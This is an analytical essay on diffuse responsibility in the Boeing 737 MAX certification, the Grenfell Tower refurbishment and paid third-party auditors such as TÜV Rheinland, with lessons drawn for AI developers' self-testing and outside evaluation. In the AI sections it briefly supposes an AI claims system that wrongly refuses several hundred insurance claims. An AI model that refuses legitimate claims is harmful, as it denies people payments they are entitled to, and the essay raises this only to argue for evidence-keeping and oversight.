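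| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Officials who agreed hours later to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative accepted a delay of the repair until 2020, and the FAA learned of the fault after the first crash |

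FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds, so the 2012 result should have been alarming. Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents. When the committee asked why Boeing had never sent those documents to the FAA, the company replied that nobody had required it to. The committee accepts that the representatives broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent.

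Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and it often reads like a prosecutor's case. But they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and the facts in the table come largely from Boeing's own documents. The staff were also more cautious where the evidence was thinner, leaving open, for example, whether Boeing deliberately timed its request to change the manual to coincide with the redesign.

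### Pilots, suppliers and two employees

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

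Early suspicion fell on the pilots and airlines, and some of it was justified. The European Union had banned Lion Air for nine years, and Indonesian investigators rejected a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because they showed a different aircraft. The same fault had occurred on a flight the previous day, when a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the tail control. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it. In the Ethiopian case, American accident investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

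The captains in both crashes had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and Boeing had removed MCAS, the system that was pushing the nose down, from their manual. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that the belief that US-trained pilots would have coped was "presumptuous and not supported by fact". The pilots were in a moral crumple zone, and the first official warnings after the Lion Air crash did little to shift blame away from them. Neither Boeing nor the FAA mentioned MCAS by name in those warnings, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines only when they asked.

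Blame next fell on suppliers. Boeing publicly blamed its software supplier for the sensor warning that did not work, although Boeing had tested and approved the software in 2015. A Florida repair firm that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor lost its FAA certificate in October 2019. Almost a year later, the committee complained that the FAA had still not penalised Boeing for delivering about 200 aircraft with a warning that Boeing knew did not work.

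The problem of many hands arose within Boeing itself, where responsibility was hard to locate even for the people who formally held it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had called a failure catastrophic. He said he had relied on the engineers. Asked about his authority over them, he replied that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

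The FAA could truthfully say that Boeing had misled it, but that excuses its certification of the MAX better than its conduct in the months between the two crashes. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told investigators that he was unfamiliar with the details of that estimate.

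Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee considered this the most damning fact, and it is hard to disagree. A certification regime is hollow if a manufacturer can meet every formal duty while its delegates keep a "catastrophic" test result to themselves.

### The criminal case, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, the same day, filed an agreement to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its employees had intentionally deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. Prosecutors stated in the agreement that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

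Prosecutors then charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737. He had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, and had boasted to a colleague about the money he saved the company by talking airlines out of simulator training. His lawyers argued that engineers had never told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal means only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, but it left no individual convicted of the fraud Boeing had admitted. The story of two rogue employees was never very convincing, because avoiding simulator training had been a goal of the whole MAX programme and Boeing had given Forkner's team an award for its work on the training.

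Prosecutors did not consult the victims' families about the agreement, and in 2020 they told a representative of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. A judge later held that this violated the families' legal rights but that he could not change the agreement's terms.

Prosecutors revived the case in May 2024, declaring that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing disputed this, but agreed that July to plead guilty. The court rejected the plea deal in December, according to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The judge objected in part that he would have too little say over the independent monitor who was to watch Boeing. The next deal, in May 2025, had no such monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing accepted terms worth $1.1 billion and would choose its own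 compliance consultant, and that prosecutors would drop the charge. Prosecutors defended the deal by citing the risk of losing at trial and changes that Boeing had made, according to a separate article in Fortune (2025). They also said that the families of 110 victims supported settling before trial or did not oppose the deal. The judge dismissed the case on 6 November 2025.

Other families appealed and lost. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, that prosecutors had consulted the families sufficiently about the new 2025 agreement, and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the charge served the public interest. It also held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime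 Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called that challenge premature in 2023. The complaint has some force, since Boeing's own breach made the challenge moot. Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court refused a rehearing in May. Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

The same families got more from the civil courts. Naoise Connolly Ryan, the first person named in the failed appeal, lost her husband Mick, a United Nations worker, in the Ethiopian crash. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded the family $29 million, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). She also heard Boeing accept 100% of the responsibility in open court for the first time, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Because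 Boeing admitted liability, the family was compensated without anyone having to prove which engineer or manager had been at fault, but Boeing's managers also didn't have to explain their decisions to that jury.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions address specific failures in the MCAS case. The FAA must now approve each of a manufacturer's representatives individually. Supervisors who harass or pressure these representatives face civil penalties, and the company may not stop the representatives from talking to the FAA. If a system can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must disclose how it works and how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical systems, it must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

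Congress has already relaxed one provision, under which new airliners would need modern crew alerting after two years. When Boeing was about to miss that deadline with two more versions of the MAX, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

The law also created an expert panel to examine how manufacturers were using their delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024 and found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety. Boeing had reorganised its unit of representatives, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish a representative through pay or by ranking them higher on the list for furlough. A manager can do either without saying anything that would count as harassment. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and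 resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

A month before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening blew out of an almost new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The accident showed problems in Boeing's factories, but it is weak evidence about whether the reform of design approval worked. The new disclosure duties are hard to assess from outside because, if they work, the manufacturer changes a dangerous design before the public hears of it.

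Meanwhile, the FAA has been returning certification powers to Boeing. After the crashes it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorization for three years, and that September Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that production quality had been comparable in both sets of weeks over eight months, so Boeing could again certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

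Alternating weeks are a sensible test, and they give regulators better evidence than they usually have when deciding whether to trust a company. But everyone at Boeing knew that the test was under way and what depended on it. The test also covered only the last step, which is the easiest to check. As the trade publication Airways noted, the restored power applies to individual finished aircraft, not to approval of the design, which is the stage where the flaws in MCAS were missed.

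### The case for delegation, and against too much blame

A serious argument for delegation is that the people who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best. A government agency cannot match their pay or keep a specialist for every component. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even then, its engineers would be reviewing designs they had not worked on. Delegation also frees inspectors for other work. When Boeing resumed issuing some of the certificates in 2025, the FAA planned to send more inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they can catch a fault before a panel covers it.

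Boeing's representatives on the MAX had the expertise, and some of them raised concerns that the crashes later confirmed, but the route for getting those concerns to the FAA failed. If FAA engineers had done the work without Boeing's test results, they might well have missed the problem. This is a good argument for keeping delegation and protecting the representatives, as the 2020 law tries to do, but a weaker one for letting the company pay and promote them.

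A second objection is that blame can make flying more dangerous. Only the pilots, mechanics and controllers involved in a near-accident know most of what investigators want to learn about it, and they will keep quiet if an honest report could end their careers. Since 1976, NASA has therefore run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reported within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots would hesitate to confess to the FAA, which can take away their licences.

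The MAX record supports the objection up to a point. The Lion Air captain's incomplete log shows how much harm one missing report can do, although his reason for leaving out the switches is unclear. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report problems. But 49% thought that nobody would act on safety concerns, and leniency doesn't address that. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, did speak up. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme asking for a meeting about safety, and at the meeting he suggested halting production, as the military would. By his account, he was told that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

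The two aims conflict less than they seem to. A rule can protect a mechanic who reports a mistake and still penalize the company that ignores the report. The Ryan verdict required no finding against any individual employee, so it gave engineers no new reason to hide things from investigators. The conflict is sharpest when individuals are criminally prosecuted, which in this case led to one trial and no conviction.

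### What carries over to AI developers

A company that tests its own AI model before release has much in common with Boeing. Its testers know the model better than outsiders do but depend on the company for their pay. Private auditors hired by the company face a related conflict. A late change can invalidate an earlier test, as the 2016 redesign did, and a developer can present a substantially new capability as a small update. Legal protection for testers who contact a regulator, and a duty to hand over unfavourable results, would make as much sense for AI as for aircraft.

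Boeing's representatives exercised power delegated by the FAA, which could withdraw their authority, refuse a certificate or ground the fleet. In most countries no regulator has to approve an AI model before release, so a developer that tests its own model acts only for itself. Giving the developer's testers the right to report a danger would achieve little if the agency that received the report could not delay the release.

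Aviation also has clearer measures of failure than AI. A response time of ten seconds is plainly too long when the guidance assumes four, but AI testers often disagree about what a worrying result means, which makes it easier for a company to explain one away. A plane crash can't go unnoticed, and dedicated investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders to find out what happened. When an AI system wrongly refuses a few hundred insurance claims, there may be no investigation.

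Confidential reporting would probably transfer better, because engineers who see a model misbehave in testing are in much the same position as a pilot after a near miss. But aviation has many thousands of pilots, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so removing the names from a report might not hide which company, or even which team, it came from.

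## Grenfell Tower: responsibility spread across a building's suppliers

More than a dozen organisations took part in refurbishing Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council flats in west London. Each held part of the important knowledge about the project, whereas Boeing held most of it for the 737 MAX. The refurbishment, finished in 2016, covered the block in foam insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor spread into the new cladding and up the building, killing 72 people.

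The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It concluded that all the deaths were avoidable and that the makers of the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest. The table lists the organisations in order from manufacturers to the government ministry, with the report's main finding on each. The last column gives the position each had taken by the end of the hearings in November 2022, as described by the inquiry's lead counsel, Richard Millett, in his closing statement (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2022).

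| Organisation | What the inquiry found | Its own position |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic, maker of the panels | Deliberately concealed how dangerous they were | Blameless; the insulation makers misled the market |
| Celotex, maker of most of the insulation | Dishonestly marketed it for tall buildings after a rigged fire test | The panels spread the fire; its misleading brochure misled nobody |
| Kingspan, maker of the rest | Knowingly created a false market for its foam on tall buildings | "Shortcomings" in testing, but the panels alone were to blame |
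| Building Research Establishment, test house | Lacked rigour and left itself open to manipulation by manufacturers | Nobody had put this wall through its large-scale test |
| British Board of Agrément, certifier | Accommodated customers instead of insisting on high standards | Sorry for any errors; designers misread its certificates |
| Studio E, architect | Failed to recognise that the panels were dangerous | Defensive; made no closing statement on the wider issues |
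| Exova, fire consultant | Never completed its fire safety strategy | Blameless; any omissions made no difference |
| Rydon, main contractor | Was casual about fire safety and left responsibilities unclear | Blameless; reasonably relied on Studio E and Harley |
| Harley, cladding subcontractor | Gave too little thought to fire safety at every stage | Some failings, but it was carrying out other people's design |
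| Kensington and Chelsea council, building control | Failed to check that the design met the regulations | Admitted serious failures |
| Tenant Management Organisation, which ran the block for the council | Chose the architect carelessly and neglected fire safety | No better or worse than other landlords |
| Housing ministry | Knew of the danger and failed to act | Admitted faults in regulation, but criticised the whole project team |

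### Certificates that proved less than people thought

The government's guidance for tall buildings called for cladding with a "class 0" surface. This rating was based on small tests of a single product, which revealed little about how a complete wall would burn. In 2001 the government tested a full wall with similar panels, and it burned fast and fiercely. Officials did not disclose the result, and they left class 0 in the guidance.

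Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat or fold them into box-like "cassettes", as Harley did at Grenfell. In a 2004 test, cassettes earned only class E on the European scale, far below the class B that the guidance treated as equivalent to class 0. The certifier, which never saw that result, wrote in its 2008 certificate that the panels "may be regarded" as class 0 and didn't clearly exclude cassettes.

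Kingspan relied for about a decade on a fire test of a product it no longer sold. It also had a certificate that wrongly described its foam as suitable for treatment as a "material of limited combustibility". The wording came from a council building control officer in Herefordshire, and Kingspan staff joked that they had got it "without even getting any real ale down him". Celotex went further by placing boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, at critical points on the rig for its 2014 test and then leaving them out of its sales literature.

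Celotex accepted that its brochure was misleading but argued that nobody had read it properly, because a careful reader would have seen that the tested wall was quite unlike Grenfell's. Harley argued that reading the panel certificate would only have confirmed what it already believed. Millett pointed out that a certificate nobody on the design team had read properly could then excuse both its author and the people who should have read it.

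A certificate is useful because a small contractor can't fire-test a wall for every job. But it covers only what the manufacturer asked the tester to assess, on the sample that the manufacturer supplied. At Grenfell, people took it to mean that the tower's wall, with its particular fixings and insulation, was safe.

### How each firm relied on another

Rydon contracted to design and build the refurbishment, and passed the design work on to Studio E, the architect, and to Harley. Harley relied on Studio E, Rydon, Exova and the council's inspectors. Exova issued three versions of an outline strategy. In each, it provisionally accepted the cladding proposals and promised a fuller analysis, which it never delivered. According to the council, Rydon didn't hire its own fire consultant partly because it treated the building control officers as one, though they were supposed to be checking Rydon's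 work.

Nobody had drawn up a table of who was responsible for which part of the design. The final report concluded that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for their safety. A contract can set out who will pay if a task goes wrong, but it doesn't make anyone do the task. Each time a company passed on the duty, it seems to have become less curious about whether the materials were safe.

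The conduct before the fire was probably negligence more often than blame avoidance. The manufacturers deceived people on purpose, but mainly to sell more panels and foam, and there is no sign that anyone arranged the chain of contracts to escape a manslaughter charge. The chain still gave every firm a defence afterwards. The Tenant Management Organisation also had the defence that Hood calls herding, that it had done only what other landlords did. Hundreds of high-rise buildings in 25 council areas had cladding that failed the government's tests after the fire.

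### The merry-go-round

Millett had expected this. Building's *Finger pointing kicks off the second phase of the Grenfell Tower inquiry* quotes his warning that anyone who believed the firms' opening statements would conclude that nobody had made a serious mistake. He called the blame-shifting a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". The parties were still blaming one another on day 312 of that phase, when he told the inquiry that if everything they had said was correct, "nobody was to blame for the Grenfell Tower fire". He then showed a diagram of who blamed whom, which he called a spider's web.

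He also noted that firms would take a narrow view of causation when discussing their own conduct and a broad one when discussing everyone else's. Kingspan's barrister argued that the panels played such a dominant role that it made no difference whether the insulation could burn. Rydon argued that Exova should have finished its work, but also doubted that Exova would have objected to the materials if it had.

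Such arguments can all be true at once. If an architect and an inspector both miss a dangerous panel, and the contractor would have ignored a warning from either, each can say that speaking up would have changed nothing. This defence gets stronger for each of them as more people fail. Millett therefore urged the inquiry to ask whether each failure had a "material bearing" on the fire instead of whether the fire would have happened without it. A criminal court has less freedom to change the test in this way.

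The firms deserve some sympathy. Millett accepted that some of the accusations were obviously justified, and Harley had bought from manufacturers who deceived their customers. The police were also investigating manslaughter throughout, and few defence lawyers would advise a client to confess in public during such an investigation. But central and local government did admit fault, and counsel for some of the bereaved and survivors told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that no one else had accepted any responsibility.

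By then, the Tenant Management Organisation existed only to respond to legal proceedings and help the inquiry. Its leaders, appointed after the fire, thought it inappropriate to criticise what their predecessors had done, so the organisation could appear before the inquiry but had no one willing to explain its past actions.

### Established facts and postponed sanctions

A British public inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence, but the Inquiries Act 2005 forbids it from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. To get witnesses to talk, the Attorney General promised in 2020 that prosecutors would not use a person's oral evidence to the inquiry against that person. This is sensible if the aim is to learn what happened, but it also means that prosecutors can't simply reuse the most revealing testimony in court.

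Detectives started work in June 2017, alongside the inquiry, and later checked their evidence against its final report. They have examined the roles of 15,000 people and 700 organisations and gathered 165 million electronic files, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track*. They sent prosecutors the last of their files, which cover 54 people and 20 organisations, on 30 September 2026, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) lists the housing ministry and the council among the 20 organisations, so their admissions did not keep them out of the files.

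By early December 2026, prosecutors had charged nobody over the refurbishment. When the inquiry reported in 2024, they expected to announce any charges at the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *The Grenfell fire inquiry has ended with a damning report*. They have since promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. Inside Housing's *Charging files on up to 57 people and 20 firms* described a trial before 2029, 12 years after the fire, as unlikely.

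It is unclear how much of this delay the inquiry caused. The detective in charge said it may have slowed the criminal investigation but had not damaged it, according to Housing Today's *Grenfell inquiry ‘slowed down’ criminal investigation but did not damage it*. An investigation of 700 organisations would have been slow anyway. Holding the trials first would have delayed the inquiry's findings, and thousands of people living behind similar panels needed to know quickly what was wrong with the panels.

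The criminal case has delayed a lesser sanction. In early 2025 the government opened investigations that could have barred seven suppliers from public contracts. Police and prosecutors feared that these might prejudice a trial, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the criminal investigation must take priority. That left the firms waiting for a verdict that might never come. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports lawyers' doubts about cases with so many potential defendants and such complex chains of responsibility. Corporate manslaughter also requires proof that the way senior managers ran the organisation was a substantial part of a gross failure, which is easier to show in a family firm than in a multinational.

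Civil claims brought some compensation sooner. In 2023, about 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents settled with a group of companies and public bodies for around £150 million. Because there was no trial, those companies and public bodies did not have to explain their actions to a civil court.

### What the Building Safety Act changed

Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 before the Grenfell inquiry published its final report. The Act's strictest rules apply to residential buildings in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. Each must have an accountable person, normally whoever owns the shared parts or has to repair them. If there are several, one is the principal accountable person and must register the building and prepare a report on its fire and structural risks. Hiring a managing agent does not remove these duties. Breaching them without a reasonable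 excuse is a crime if it puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury.

The title is slightly misleading, because the accountable person is usually a company. The bill had originally required a building safety manager as well, but the government dropped that role before the bill became law. Managers can still face prosecution if the company's offence involved their consent or neglect, though residents may have to work out who they are. (British banks must name an individual manager for each important duty.)

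A new tall block now needs approval at three gateways. The developer must deal with fire safety in the planning application, obtain approval of the detailed design before work starts, and obtain a completion certificate before residents move in. A new Building Safety Regulator controls the last two, so the developer can no longer choose a private inspector, who would have an interest in being hired again. Major changes to an approved design also need the regulator's consent, a relevant check because much of the trouble at Grenfell began with substitutions. Many approvals in 2025 took far longer than the 12-week target for new buildings, which delayed both new homes and the removal of old cladding.

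The Act also requires a "golden thread", a digital record of how the builders designed and built the block and how its owners have maintained it. A later owner can use the record to learn what is inside a wall without cutting into it. Such a record would have made the Grenfell investigation easier, but it can only preserve what people put into it. A truthful entry that Arconic's panels had a class 0 certificate would have repeated the original error.

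Residents also have longer to sue. The Defective Premises Act 1972 originally gave them six years from completion to claim for a home unfit to live in. They now have 15 years, or 30 if the work was finished before 28 June 2022. The extra time matters because defects in cladding can go unnoticed until there is a fire. Cladding manufacturers face a similar 30-year liability if a home is unfit to live in because they sold a defective product or made misleading statements about it. This makes it harder for them to rely on the argument that somebody else chose their panels.

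### Companies behind a shell

Developers often create a separate company for each block, sell the flats and then wind the company up. They have ordinary reasons for this, such as letting a bank lend against a single project. But residents who discover a dangerous wall ten years later may have a valid claim against a company with no money.

The hypothetical claim with a 60% chance of recovering 10 million is worth 6 million against a firm that can pay in full. Against a shell company with 1 million left, it is worth 0.60 × 1 million = 600,000, however good the evidence.

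A building liability order closes this gap. Where a company is liable for a fire or structural risk, the High Court can make an associated company jointly and severally liable too, if that is "just and equitable". Companies are associated if one controlled the other, or a third controlled both, at any time since the work began. The court can therefore still make an associated company liable after the shell has been sold or dissolved. A remediation contribution order similarly lets a tribunal make developers, landlords and their associates pay towards repairs without proof of fault.

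The courts have used both powers firmly. In *381 Southwark Park Road v Click St Andrews* (2024), the High Court made the first building liability order. A company created for one project had removed the roof of a London block to add flats, damaged the building and gone into liquidation. The judge made its parent company liable without requiring the parent to be at fault. In *Crest Nicholson v Ardmore* (2025), the court ordered companies in a contractor's group to cover an award of about £15 million after the contractor had gone into administration. It also made them responsible in advance for fire safety liabilities that the claimant had yet to prove.

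Tribunals have gone further. In the *Vista Tower* decision of January 2025, one ordered a developer and more than 70 associated companies, many linked to it through shared directors, to pay about £13 million towards repairs to a block in Stevenage. In *Triathlon Homes* (2025), the Court of Appeal upheld orders worth about £18 million over flats in London's former Olympic village. The developer and its parent had objected that the group had changed hands since the flats were built, so new investors would pay for old mistakes. That objection is fair, but the alternative was to leave the bill with taxpayers, who were not at fault and had not profited from the flats.

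In *URS v BDW* (2025), a housebuilder repaired towers it no longer owned and then sued the engineers who had designed them. The Supreme Court held that the builder could bring the claim even though no resident had sued it. If the ruling had gone the other way, a builder that discovered a danger would have had a reason to wait until it was sued before making repairs.

Claimants still have limited power to get information. The Act lets them ask a court to order disclosure of a company's associates, but in *BDW v Ardmore* (2025) the High Court held that only the company with the original liability has to answer, not the associates themselves. Building liability orders also move money between companies without requiring any director to explain why the wall was dangerous.

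### A product built on another firm's model

A software company that builds a claims system on another firm's AI model is in much the same position as Harley with its panels. It did not make the main component, can't easily test it, and has a document from the manufacturer reporting good results. Those results usually describe the model by itself, just as class 0 described only a surface, not the whole wall. They may not hold once the software company adds its own instructions, connects a database and sets the system to refuse doubtful claims, so an insurer that asks only whether the model passed its tests is repeating the mistake made at Grenfell.

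An AI system's decisions are harder to trace than a building's faults in some ways and easier in others. Grenfell's wall stayed in place, and police now keep more than 27,000 exhibits in a warehouse, down to the screws. An AI developer can replace a model overnight, and a claimant who complains six months later may find that the version that refused the claim no longer exists. But software can record every input, output and version number at little cost, and if the developer keeps the old model, investigators can rerun it on the same claim. Whether the evidence survives therefore depends mostly on whether someone was required to keep it.

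Gateways are harder to apply to AI because models change quickly. A tower may get new cladding once in thirty years, so a review lasting several months is tolerable, but a model may change several times during that review. Requiring fresh approval for every update would stop most of them, including security repairs, while approving only the first version would repeat the problem of Kingspan's outdated test. The Act's distinction between major and minor changes is a better starting point, although it is easier to tell that a builder has swapped zinc for plastic-cored aluminium than that an update has made a model worse at reading medical records.

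Building liability orders would only partly carry over to AI. They could make a wealthy AI company liable for a risky product it sold through a subsidiary with no assets. But if a small start-up built on an unrelated developer's model, harmed people and went bankrupt, the developer would not be liable under such an order, because the orders apply only to companies under common control and these two are linked only by a contract.

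## Auditors paid by the firms they check: breast implants, Gujarat factories and AI laboratories

The body that certified Grenfell's cladding panels earned its fees from the manufacturers it assessed. Many third-party audits, which are done by a body other than the audited firm or the regulator, work this way. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and New York employers can choose who audits their hiring software. The usual worry is that such auditors will be lenient to keep their clients.

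But an audit can shift blame even if the auditor is honest. When something goes wrong, the firm can point to its certificate, and the auditor can point to the law or contract that limited what it had to inspect. If both are right, the injured person has nobody to hold responsible, and the audit may not have made the product any safer.

### The certificate for PIP's breast implants

From about 2001, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone, which reportedly cost a seventh as much as the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, by which time several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. The company collapsed that year, and in 2013 a Marseille court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

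PIP's implants had a valid certificate throughout. In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a high-risk medical device until a "notified body" has certified it. National authorities approve these bodies, most of which are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, in 1997.

TÜV Rheinland had to examine the file describing the implant's design and PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for buying materials and for making and testing implants. It then had to return periodically to check that PIP still followed the procedures. The EU directive allowed surprise visits but did not require them. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland certified the implant as described in the file, which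 specified the approved gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, in February 2017, the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the directive was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when they could claim damages from a notified body. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to be suspicious.

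The ruling follows the text of the directive, but the duty it describes has a gap. An auditor that visits by appointment and never opens the accounts will rarely find evidence of fraud, so it will rarely have to investigate, which makes it legally safer to know less. TÜV Rheinland's best reply is that a notified body is not a police force, and that a manufacturer prepared to hide drums of silicone would also forge its invoices. This is partly true, but suppliers keep their own copies of invoices, and comparing the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold would not have taken long.

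French courts, looking at the same visits, disagreed with one another for years.

| Date | French court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable; must make interim payments of €3,000 each to more than 1,600 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable, because it had met its obligations |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in a separate case; must pay €60 million to 20,000 women |
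| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, the highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 decision and sent the case to Paris |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Negligent, in a case that then involved about 2,700 women |

One reason the women pursued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was that it was the only solvent company left. PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance covered only operations in France, a restriction that the EU's Court of Justice allowed to stand in 2020. TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too, which is true, but it could also have been careless.

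The European Commission responded in 2013 by recommending surprise visits at least once every three years, tests on samples, and a comparison of materials bought with products made. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since 2021, makes surprise visits compulsory but requires only one every five years. The notified body must keep the schedule of these visits secret, and a lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

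These improvements deal directly with how PIP cheated. But PIP used industrial silicone for about nine years, and the new minimum might have produced only one surprise visit in that time. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their notified body, a model that the EU's AI Act also uses for some high-risk systems.

### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

Researchers have directly tested whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of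 Polluting Firms*.

The researchers left 240 factories under the old system and put 233, picked at random, under a new one. They assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and took the same readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

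The researchers also took their own readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
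| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Pollution at the end | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

As a result, false reports fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The fall in pollution came mainly from the worst polluters, which the board was also most likely to punish. The board could cut off a factory's electricity or close it. Without that threat, honest reports might have revealed the pollution without reducing it.

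Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest people. The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the improvement, though, because every factory in it got random assignment, central payment and re-checking together. The fixed fee was also higher than many auditors had been earning, which may have paid for more careful measurement. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest, so comparing the two years hints at its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real.

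A made-up example shows why this matters for anyone who can copy only part of the design. Suppose an auditor who reports a violation has a 50% chance of losing a client worth 100,000 in future fees, which is an expected loss of 50,000. If a false report has a 10% chance of coming to light and would then cost the auditor 200,000, the expected loss from lying is 20,000, so the auditor is financially better off lying.

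Random assignment removes the 50,000, since the factory can no longer drop the auditor, and honesty becomes the better choice. Re-checking more often would also work, even if the factory still chose its auditor, because lying costs 60,000 when the chance of exposure rises to 30%. But if nobody ever re-checks, lying costs nothing, and random assignment only makes the auditor indifferent between lying and honesty. A lazy auditor would still save a day's work by inventing the readings. Re-checking therefore probably accounted for much of the improvement in Gujarat, though the experiment doesn't prove it. The pollution board adopted random assignment in 2015.

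### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have paid for or permitted outside tests of their models for years, but the testers usually worked remotely. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. No law required this, although companies had also pledged to use independent evaluators under a White House accord.

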